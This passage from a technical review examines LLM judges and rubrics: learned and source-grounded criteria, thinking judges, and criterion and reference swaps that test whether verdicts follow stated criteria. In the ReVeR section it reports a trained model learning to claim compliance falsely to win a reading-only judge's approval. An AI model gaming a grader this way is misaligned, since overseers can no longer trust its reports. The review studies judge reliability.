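| No thinking, seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.16 |
| No thinking, supplied rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.28 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.82 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points, compared with 4.5 for the seven examples, and needed far less computation. The two smaller models also gained about 10 points each. However, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, still scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on harder chat and safety. Thinking also raised the share of the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts that stayed the same when the answers changed places, from 83.4% to 91.3%.

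Safety was the exception. The supplied rubric beat thinking by 95.3% to 87.7% for the largest model and by 84.5% to 71.7% for the middle one, though not for the smallest. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on specific policies, which their rubrics spelled out. This seems plausible, since a judge can't reliably infer a policy it has never seen.

### What the accuracy gains leave open

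These gains don't show that the stated criteria determined the verdicts. The thinking judges in Jayarao and colleagues' main comparison received only the instruction and the two answers, so their improvement didn't depend on being asked to write criteria. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 19 points on reasoning tasks and only one on ordinary chat. This would make sense if thinking mainly helped the judge solve the problem and identify the correct answer. Liu and colleagues likewise report that a model's reasoning and judging abilities are closely related, especially in mathematics and coding.

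EvalPlanner's results also suggest that a plan can help for reasons other than its criteria. In a smaller experiment, accuracy on RewardBench was 83.9% with plans restricted to a list of criteria and 86.8% with plans that had no set form. The untrained model scored 84.0%. Plans with no set form can include a complete solution. For one geometry problem, EvalPlanner's plan solves for the missing angle, 76°, before listing any evaluation criteria. A judge could reach the right verdict by looking for "76" in the answers and ignoring the list.

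Writing more text also gives a model more computation before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the limit on the judge's output from 512 to 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-GRM's 2.4-point drop without principle generation is better evidence that writing criteria helps, but removing the principles also removes text in which the model could work out its preference. Replacing the criteria inside the trace with a different rubric of similar length would be more informative.

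## Criteria fixed before judging begins

Other systems finish the rubric before the judge starts and put it in the judge's prompt. They differ mainly in what the rubric's writer reads: earlier preference pairs, the task alone, a source document, or the answers the judge will grade. A writer that reads those answers can tailor the criteria to them, but the criteria may then favour one answer.

### Learning one rubric from preference pairs

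Xie and colleagues learn a single general rubric from examples and then use it for every question. Each example has a task $x_i$, a preferred answer $y_i^+$ and a rejected answer $y_i^-$. The aim is to find the set of criteria $R$, out of a pool of candidates, with which a judge picks the preferred answer most often:

$$\hat{R} = \underset{R}{\text{argmax}}\ \big|\{\, i : \text{the judge, given } R, \text{ picks } y_i^+ \,\}\big|$$

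The bars count the pairs the judge gets right, and the formula selects the $R$ with the highest count. A large pool has too many subsets to try them all, so the method works in steps.

In the first step, a model (Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba) writes criteria for one pair of answers at a time. It receives the task, both answers and a label showing which one people preferred, and is prompted to analyse the differences and write criteria that rank the preferred answer higher. A judge then compares the same two answers using those criteria. The criteria pass if the judge picks the preferred answer. Otherwise, the model receives a description of the failure and revises them, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, 86.1% of first drafts passed this check, and revision raised the figure to 95.8%.

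Criteria from different pairs overlap, so the second step selects a varied set. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, and criteria with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If $E$ is the matrix with the vectors of all $n$ criteria as its columns, the coding rate of the set is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det\Big(I + \frac{E^\top E}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

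Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that sets how small a difference in meaning counts. The determinant grows with the volume the vectors span, so vectors pointing in different directions score higher than vectors bunched together.

Suppose that every vector has length 1, $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, and the logarithm is natural. The first line below is a rubric with one criterion, the second adds an exact duplicate, and the third adds an unrelated criterion whose vector is at right angles to the first:

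$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 2) = 0.549$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 = 0.549$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 = 0.693$$

The duplicate adds nothing to the score, while the unrelated criterion raises it. In a larger set, a duplicate lowers the score because the formula divides by the number of criteria. For example, adding a copy of one criterion to the pair in the third line lowers the score from 0.693 to 0.679.

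The program repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the coding rate most and stops adding when the gain drops below 0.002. It processes ten preference pairs at a time, selecting from both the criteria it has kept and the new ones, and finishes after two batches in a row bring too little gain. Xie and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5. On HelpSteer3, the process ended after seven batches (70 pairs) with about 60 criteria.

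In the last step, a model groups these criteria under five headings, each with specific checks. The headings are factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context and tone of the conversation.

The selection step doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, although that is the stated aim. Adding a criterion such as "mentions a colour" to a medical rubric would raise the rubric's coding rate considerably, because no other criterion resembles it. Only the earlier check against the labels can keep such a criterion out.

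### What 70 pairs achieved

On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, Qwen3-8B scored 74.37% without a rubric and 80.91% with the rubric learned from 70 pairs. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. The rubric-guided judge thus scored higher using far fewer pairs, although it took a majority vote of ten judgments.

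Other comparisons are less favourable to the learned rubric. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama scored 86.50%. With the larger Qwen3-32B as judge, the learned rubric scored 82.27%, slightly below an earlier method for extracting principles from preferences (82.57%) and a hand-written prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark (83.22%), though it beat both on the average of four benchmarks. In one case the rubric made a judge worse, lowering Qwen3-14B's score from 87.70% to 83.15% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist attractive style.

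Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with Qwen3-32B as the judge (accuracy in per cent):

| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Full method | 82.27 | 88.11 |
| Criteria written once, never revised | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Criteria revised without the check | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Random selection in place of the coding rate | 79.11 | 86.80 |
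| Flat list in place of headings | 81.14 | 87.41 |

Random selection still gave more than half of the full method's gain on RewardBench 2, so having any reasonable list of criteria accounted for much of the benefit. The check against the labels added only 0.29 points on RewardBench 2, which is within the variation between runs, but it added 2.32 points on RM-Bench, well outside that variation.

### How far this rubric is decoupled

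The learned rubric is explicit and fixed in advance, so it doesn't change with the answers the judge receives. Decoupling in a stronger sense would also require the criteria to control the verdict. The method's own check is weak evidence that they do.

The model that writes the criteria has access to which answer should win, and the criteria pass the check if a judge picks that answer with them in its prompt, even though it might have picked the same answer without them. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the same judge chose the preferred answer in these pairs without criteria, so the 86.1% pass rate for first drafts has no baseline. If the judge were right on 80% of the pairs without criteria, most of the passes would be little evidence of the criteria's quality.

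A criterion can also pass for a bad reason. If people preferred the curt reply A in the painkiller example, "answers in one sentence" would pass the check as easily as "states the dose limit". Selecting criteria by coding rate would probably keep both, because they mean different things.

An obvious test would give the judge an irrelevant rubric of similar length, or give each pair the criteria written for another pair. If accuracy rose as much as before, the content of the criteria couldn't be the reason. Xie and colleagues report neither experiment. The closest comparisons, in the table above, all use sensible criteria from the same source. In a separate analysis, they removed each of the five headings in turn, and accuracy fell by between 3.7 and 7.1 points, with the largest drop when they removed clarity. This is evidence that the rubric's text affects the verdicts, but it doesn't show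 whether reversing a criterion would reverse the verdicts.

Five complete reruns, each on different pairs, produced five different rubrics with almost the same accuracy on RewardBench 2 (mean 82.15%, standard deviation 0.35). The rubrics may contain the same few standards in different words, or the judge may need only a general reminder to check facts and instructions before relying on standards it already had.

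Xie and colleagues also say that details from particular cases act as "concrete anchors" and guide the judge by analogy. A criterion from a recipe question, such as "names the right kind of soy sauce", doesn't literally apply to a question about tablets, but it might prompt the judge to look for precise names and amounts. A rubric that works this way is partly an example, so editing its literal meaning might not change the verdict as the editor expects. However, examples alone can't account for the gain. When Qwen3-8B received five actual preference pairs in place of a rubric, its score on RewardBench 2 fell from 74.37% to 72.57%. The final headings and checks also contain few details from individual cases.

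The rubric's five headings are so general that none mentions dose limits. The closest check is "Cover all major aspects implied by the prompt", so the judge has to decide for itself whether the maximum dose is a major aspect. Another check requires concise wording and a third requires concrete detail and depth, but the rubric has no weights to settle which matters more. The hospital's pharmacist could read the rubric and add a line about doses, but until she does, the standard that matters most for this question remains implicit.

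### Criteria from the task alone

ReVeR, the system in which Liu and Wang derive criteria from the task alone, first reasons about what the user wants, what the request implies and how an answer could fail. It then writes two types of criterion. A hard rule is a requirement that an answer either meets or doesn't, and a principle is a quality that the judge scores from 0 to 100. With $h$ as the number of hard rules that the answer meets and $\bar{p}$ as its average score on the principles, the total is

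$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so a high score on it can't make up for breaking a hard rule. If the hard rule is "states the dose limit" and the principle is "is considerate", a reply that states the limit but scores only 20 for considerateness would get 1 + 20/101 = 1.198. It would beat a perfectly considerate reply that omits the limit, which would get 0 + 100/101 = 0.990.

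ReVeR's judge grades one answer at a time and can run short programs to check requirements such as word counts. This protects it from answers that merely claim to follow the rules. Liu and Wang also trained a model on verdicts from a rival judge that only reads and compares answers. After that training, 56 of the model's 541 answers on an instruction-following test explicitly claimed to comply, up from 1 before, and its strict accuracy fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with ReVeR made at most 2 such claims.

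ReVeR's training data also limits the answers' influence on the rubrics. A stronger model wrote each rubric from the task and judged the two answers separately, without knowing which one people preferred. That preference label only determined whether an example was kept, and 73.2% of 41,388 examples were. This is stricter than Xie and colleagues' procedure, in which the rubric writer has the label from the start. The answers still have some influence, because the filter favours rubrics that happened to separate the pair correctly.

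That influence grew when Liu and Wang trained the rubric generator further to produce correct verdicts, the step that reduced its overlap with expert criteria. Ties earned no reward, and scores from 0 to 100 break more ties than yes-or-no rules. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. Some rubrics lost requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish and gained generic qualities such as accuracy.

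ReVeR's rubrics are therefore independent of the answers it grades, and they can be specific to the question. But they can't be adjusted when an answer contains an unexpected error, such as advice to take a painkiller with wine.

### Criteria from a source document

Writing criteria from a source document can make them more specific without showing the writer any answers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) started with roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each document and wrote questions, each with a passage from the source and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Each criterion lists required elements, expected keywords and a way to verify it. The rubrics were finished before the model being trained wrote any answers.

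During training, GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers with the rubric and the passage in its prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained, saw only the question. Llama's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7% of the available points. The same judge produced both the training rewards and these scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured its reliability against people or other judges. Tests with fixed correct answers provide better evidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9%, though this result comes from a single training run.

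Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical argument for splitting a grade into criteria. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. For the painkiller rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2, this is 100/38, or about 2.6. The benefit shrinks if the errors are related, which seems likely here because the judge scores every criterion in the same call. A judge that likes an answer's style might be generous on all three.

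These rubrics are the most clearly independent so far, and they include facts from the passage that a writer who saw only the question might not know. But each question needs a reliable document, and an answer that is correct for reasons not in the document may lose points.

### Criteria from the answers

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It has a model examine each answer in a preference pair along relevant dimensions, such as logic or safety, and quote the passage that supports each finding. A second step turns the differences between the two analyses into a short rubric. Like Xie and colleagues' method, *CDRRM* keeps a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. About 3,000 such examples are then used to train a rubric generator, which still reads both answers when in use.

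Tailored criteria can make a judge much more accurate. With Qwen3-8B models, a judge with no rubric scored 74.7% on RM-Bench, one with rubrics written in a single step scored 75.0%, and one with CDRRM's contrastive rubrics scored 86.1%.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a short paragraph, and the other is a long report with headings and bullet points that breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric has two hard rules: the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence, and it must not include headers or bullet points that the user didn't request. These rules describe the second answer's faults almost exactly. The verdict is right, but the generator had largely reached it while writing the rubric, so the judge only had to confirm it. Given two other answers, the generator would probably have written different rules. CDRRM's criteria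 are therefore highly relevant, but they aren't fixed in advance in the sense used here, even though a separate model writes them first.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues took an older rubric dataset, deleted a few criteria at random from each example, and retrained a reward model on what was left. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, but accuracy would also have changed little if the criteria had little influence on the reward model's judgments to begin with.

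A compromise is to write the rubric from sample answers that the judge won't grade. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collect eight sample answers to a question, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model drafts criteria, and whenever more than two samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. If most sample answers "give safety information", for example, the model might replace that criterion with "states the dose limit" and "warns about alcohol". The method then discards repeated criteria and any that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Rubrics grow from about 7 criteria to about 20.

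Recursive rubric decomposition also handles overlap differently from the coding rate, which compares the wording of criteria. Shen and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the criteria's scores correlate across answers, and give less weight to those that correlate strongly. Their method would therefore detect criteria that are worded differently but reward the same answers, which the coding rate would miss.

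Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. GPT-4o scored 55.6% with no rubric, 42.9% with rubrics it wrote from the task alone, 66.8% with rubrics written from sample answers, and 73.3% with the full method. The drop to 42.9% suggests that a bad rubric can be worse than none. The full method reached only 62.3% when all the sample answers came from GPT-4o, so some of the improvement may not have come from better criteria. Gemini's samples may have contained correct solutions that GPT-4o couldn't find, and a rubric written from them would work partly as an answer key.

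### Model-written and human-written criteria

The 42.9% might suggest that criteria written from the task alone are bound to be poor. *RubricBench* provides strong evidence against this, because its human annotators also wrote their rubrics without reading the answers, and those rubrics worked far better than any a model wrote. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a senior reviewer merged them. The researchers then ran each judge under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric that the judge wrote from the task, and with the human rubric. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

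| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The gap between the last two columns is about 27 points for most judges and never less than 22. Since the judge is the same in both conditions, the difference must come from the criteria. The gap also means that DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, changed its verdict on at least 27% of the pairs when it received the human rubric. The annotators hadn't read the answers, so they couldn't have shaped their rubrics to favour the right one. This comparison is therefore better evidence that criteria can affect verdicts than one that uses rubrics written with knowledge of the label.

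The gap is this large partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. They kept questions with complicated requirements, pairs where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and cases where judge models had reasoned badly. Some judges with no rubric did worse than guessing. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

A bad rubric can lead a judge to a bad verdict. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks whether the calculation is right under whatever rate the answer assumes. A judge using the model-written rubric therefore accepts an answer that makes up a rate of 3% and rejects one that asks for the rate.

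GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when it used more computation to combine more of its own rubrics, scoring 48.0% with 4 and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash did improve with more human criteria, rising from 75.4% with two to 85.3% with eight. Even two human criteria worked better than a complete rubric written by the model.

*RubricBench* also tested a version of Xie and colleagues' method, which reached 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, almost the same as that judge scored with no rubric. The method averaged 13.2 criteria per question, which suggests that the benchmark used it to write a new rubric each time instead of learning one general rubric. Its criteria covered 40.4% of the human ones, and 76.2% of its criteria matched no human criterion. *RubricBench* counts the unmatched criteria as hallucinations, which is somewhat harsh because some could be reasonable criteria that the annotators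 left out.

Even with good criteria, the judge gets about 15% of the verdicts wrong. Some of these pairs may be matters of taste where the label is debatable, but in others the judge misapplied a correct rubric. In one case, the human rubric required complete replacement code that the user could paste in. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, but still chose B because it explained the problem better.

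## Whether the verdict follows the stated criterion

A criterion swap directly tests whether the stated criterion controls the judge model's verdict. The tester replaces the criterion with one that should reverse the verdict, keeps the task and answers the same, and checks whether the verdict reverses.

Accuracy on ordinary items can't replace this test, because the criterion often favours the answer the judge would pick anyway. Suppose the hospital's pharmacist has 100 pairs of replies about painkillers, and her criterion is to prefer the reply that gives the dose limit. In 90 pairs, that reply is also the longer one. A judge that ignores her criterion and picks the longer reply gets 90 pairs right. If she reverses the criterion, the same judge gets only 10 right, while a judge that follows the criterion does about as well as before.

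Earlier studies mostly tested whether detailed instructions made judges agree more with people. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave judge models increasingly detailed prompts. The shortest requested only a quality score from 1 to 5. A longer one added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the longest also defined the criterion and described each score. Across eight datasets, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and human ratings was 0.414 with the shortest prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B gained more from the full rubric (0.294 to 0.352), while Phi-3 did worse with it (0.367 to 0.334).

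GPT-4 Turbo may have been able to apply the criteria from their names alone, or it may have made little use of the definitions. Agreement with human ratings can't show which explanation is right. Murugadoss and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model and uses no criterion. Its correlation with human ratings of fluency was 0.430, compared with 0.312 for judges given the full rubric.

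### What a swap can establish

A passed swap is evidence that the criterion's text affects the verdict on those answers. A single pass is weak evidence, since a judge guessing at random gets both the original and the reversed item right a quarter of the time. A judge that passes nearly every swap can still fail exclusivity, for instance by giving a little credit for a label showing who wrote the answer. It may also follow a complete reversal but miss a smaller change, such as from "states the dose limit" to "states the dose limit for the patient's age". A swap doesn't show whether the criterion affected the verdict directly or through the reasoning trace.

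Failed swaps also need interpretation. If the reversed criterion is "prefer the reply that leaves out the dose limit", a judge might keep its verdict because its training discourages dangerous advice. The pharmacist might welcome that, even though her text doesn't fully control the verdict.

The reversed criterion also has to be a true opposite. A reply that doesn't mention doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so a judge would be right to fail it twice. Bagaria and colleagues ran swaps on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, passed or failed each reply on one criterion, and another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases when the replies came from Gemma and 32.2% when they came from Llama. Some of the verdicts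 that didn't flip may have been correct because the criteria weren't true opposites, even though the researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand.

The companion test, which changes the reply but keeps the criterion fixed, avoids this problem. The verdict flipped in 37.7% of 493 pairs, which is still poor. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, so these figures are weak evidence about stronger judges.

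### Swapped reference answers

Many judges grade factual answers against a reference answer, which serves as the criterion. A judge may have learned a different answer in training, especially if the facts have changed. Suppose new guidance lowers a painkiller's daily limit from eight tablets to six, and the pharmacist updates the reference. A judge that learned "eight" should now accept "six" and reject "eight".

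In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created conflicts of this kind for thirteen judge models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They replaced each question's original reference with a wrong one. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, while a plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann.

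The researchers then generated a full-sentence answer to match each reference and gave the judges all four pairings:

| Reference | Answer matches | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original reference | Correct |
| Original | Swapped reference | Incorrect |
| Swapped | Swapped reference | Correct |
| Swapped | Original reference | Incorrect |

If $\text{ACC}^o$ is a judge's accuracy on the pairings with the original reference and $\text{ACC}^s$ its accuracy on those with the swapped reference, the paper's main measure is the reference-polarity accuracy gap:

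$$\text{RPAG} = \text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s$$

The size of the gap depends on how the judge combines the reference with its own knowledge. Consider four simple rules for accepting an answer, assuming that the original reference is true and the judge knows it:

| The judge accepts an answer if it | $\text{ACC}^o$ | $\text{ACC}^s$ |
|---|---|---|
| matches the reference | 100% | 100% |
| is true | 100% | 0% |
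| matches the reference and is true | 100% | 50% |
| matches the reference or is true | 100% | 50% |

All four rules give perfect accuracy with ordinary references, and only the swap separates them. These are some of the results for random swaps on SciQ, where most judges did worst (in per cent, with the drop in points):

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Drop | Accepts answer matching the swapped reference | Rejects original answer under the swapped reference |
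|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 59.8 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

(The last two columns should average to the swapped-reference accuracy. For the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B they average 84.5, a small inconsistency in the paper.)

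Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the reference when it conflicts with their knowledge. This describes Llama-3.3-70B fairly well, since it usually accepted true answers that didn't match the reference and usually rejected false answers that did. GPT-4o did use the reference, rejecting 85.5% of the true answers that didn't match it. But it also rejected 86% of the false answers that did match, as if an answer had to both match and be true. The smaller thinking model, Qwen-3-4B, behaved more as if either were enough. The verdicts of GPT-4o and Qwen-3-4B therefore depended on the stated criterion, but also on whether the judge considered the answer true.

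Plausible swaps caused smaller drops on SciQ: 22.0 points for GPT-4o, 19.1 for Qwen-3-30B, 3.5 for its thinking version and 1.3 for GPT-5. Random swaps may cause a stronger conflict because the reference can be absurd. They are also less realistic, since an updated guideline would look more like a plausible swap.

### Whether the judge's own knowledge is the cause

To test whether the conflict itself causes the errors, Lee and colleagues found questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, then used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open. Judges can therefore apply a swapped reference when it agrees with their own answer, so a general failure to follow instructions or formatting is a less likely explanation for the errors.

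Accuracy was about the same with both references, which is a little puzzling. In these cases the original reference conflicts with the judge's answer, so if conflict always caused errors, accuracy should have been clearly lower with that reference. The judge may have had only a weak preference for its own answer. The two references can also be close in meaning. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

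Other comparisons suggest that judges are more likely to override the reference when they have learned a fact firmly, though the evidence is correlational. The gap was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person than an obscure one, perhaps because judges have learned more about famous people and so have more reason to reject them as answers. The gap was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

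Instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it to use only the reference, even where the reference differed from its own knowledge, reduced the gap for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples with swapped references left the gap at 49.2. Asking for up to five points of reasoning before the verdict raised the gap to 66.2, but reduced the gap for plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8.

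Lee and colleagues read 50 of the reasoning traces in which GPT-4o changed from a right verdict to a wrong one, and found that it appealed to outside knowledge in all of them. In one, the swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the answer repeated this name, then marked the answer incorrect because the enemy should be Shere Khan.

### Whether stronger judges have the same problem

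Lee and colleagues call the failure "a more fundamental limitation of current LLM judges", partly because larger models didn't reliably do better. Their results make this claim seem too strong. GPT-5's largest drop across the eight combinations of dataset and swap type was 2.8 points, and the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary version. Thinking wasn't enough for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the difference between 40.0 and 13.8 points suggests that size may help when a model also reasons. This is only one pair of models, so the pattern may not hold for others.

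Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, are more pessimistic, arguing that bias in judge models may get worse as models become stronger. They base this on a test in which they told GPT-5.2 and several smaller models to answer multiple-choice questions from a passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made implausible claims that contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it.

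That argument is an inference from question answering, since they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge. Their judging experiment used GPT-4o on 50 items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders and 0.90 between the humans. In one example, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The reply agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful, although the prompt included an instruction not to fact-check.

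Sun and colleagues also cite a test in which GPT-5.2 had to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, but 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The model's error was relying too much on the passage. A judge that did the same would be more likely to accept a swapped reference, so the result is weak support for the claim that strong judges stick to their own knowledge.

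GPT-5's small drops are the more direct evidence about judging, but the task was simple. The judge only had to check whether a sentence contained the reference answer, and a search for matching words could do much of that. Applying a rubric with several weighted criteria may be harder.

### Swaps in which both answers are true

A judge can also fail a swap when its knowledge doesn't conflict with the criterion. Uyar, an independent researcher, tested this in two older open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, using pairs of short biographies. The paper, *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* (2026), is unreviewed.

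Both biographies in a pair describe the same person truthfully and give the same occupation, but they differ in one other fact, such as a field of work. In one pair, one biography says Loretta Graziano Breuning worked in happiness and the other says she worked in management. A weighted rubric determines which biography should win. Uyar groups four versions of the rubric into a criterion family: a base version that gives more weight to one fact, two paraphrases of that version, and a counterfactual version that gives more weight to the other fact. The test set has 600 families.

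Base accuracy is the share of families in which the judge gets the base version right. The whole-family score is the share in which it gets all four versions right. Sensitivity and invariance consider only the families with a correct base verdict:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{families with base and counterfactual right}}{\text{families with base right}}$$

$$\text{invariance} = \frac{\text{families with base and both paraphrases right}}{\text{families with base right}}$$

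The results with the standard prompt were:

| Judge | Base accuracy | Whole family | Sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.740 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.429 | 0.775 |

Uyar emphasises the difference between base accuracy and the whole-family score, 0.285 for Qwen and 0.510 for Llama. But the whole-family score can never exceed base accuracy, because a family counts only if the base verdict is right and the three other verdicts are right too. Even a judge with unrelated mistakes would score much lower on whole families. Four independent trials with a success rate of 0.783 would all succeed with probability

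$$0.783^4 \approx 0.376$$

Qwen's 0.498 is higher than this, so the fall from 0.783 is not in itself a sign that it ignored the criterion.

Sensitivity is more informative because it isolates the response to a changed meaning. If the counterfactual rubrics were as easy as the base ones and Qwen's mistakes were unrelated, its sensitivity would be about 0.783. Its actual sensitivity was only slightly lower, at 0.740. Qwen was an unreliable judge on this task, but its verdicts usually followed the rubric when the weights changed.

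Llama's results are much worse. Its sensitivity of 0.429 is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and its whole-family score is below the 0.279 expected from four independent trials at its base accuracy. A judge that keeps choosing the same biography would produce this pattern, because it gets the counterfactual wrong whenever it gets the base right.

### Answer order and stricter prompts

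The order of the biographies accounts for much of this. Uyar presented every pair in both orders and averaged the log-probabilities for each biography to get the verdict. Before averaging, the two orders gave different winners for 29.2% of Qwen's rubric versions and 94.4% of Llama's. Llama chose the biography shown first 92.2% of the time, so its averaged verdict often depended on a small difference between two strong preferences for the first position.

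Order doesn't fully explain the gap between Qwen's base accuracy and its whole-family score, which was still 0.217 in the 184 families where its choices didn't depend on order. In an audit of 50 of Qwen's failures, Uyar attributed 34 to order and 15 to a failure to follow the criterion. Uyar counted failures that fit both labels under order, so 15 may be too low.

A stricter prompt that emphasised the criterion helped Qwen but not Llama. Qwen's base accuracy rose to 0.863, its whole-family score to 0.670 and its sensitivity to about 0.85. Llama's base accuracy fell to 0.577 and its sensitivity to about 0.40, and it now chose the first biography 99.4% of the time. Emphasising the criterion therefore doesn't ensure that a judge applies it, and testing the prompt on only one model could be misleading.

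In a separate task, Uyar asked the same two models to choose between two factual answers using an answer key, then swapped the key. Both models had perfect base accuracy, and sensitivity was 0.985 for Qwen and 0.972 for Llama. Lee and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, but its accuracy with randomly swapped references was only 78.0% on PopQA and 44.2% on SciQ. The two studies used different questions, prompts and kinds of verdict. Lee and colleagues' judges graded one answer at a time, so they could reject both the true answer and the one matching the swapped reference. A judge that must choose between two answers can't reject both, so pairwise swaps may miss an unstated requirement that answers be true.

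### Tests on newer judges

None of these swaps used a judge released in 2026. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B, but reversed the numbering of the scale and left the criteria alone. If 5 means excellent and 1 means poor in the usual rubric, 1 means excellent and 5 means poor in the reversed one, so an answer that scores 4 on the usual scale should score 2 on the reversed scale. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes the two scores comparable.

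Judges can also give different scores when they grade the same answer twice with the same rubric. Kim and colleagues therefore compared agreement after reversal, $A_{\text{flip}}$, with agreement between two ordinary runs, $A_{\text{floor}}$:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

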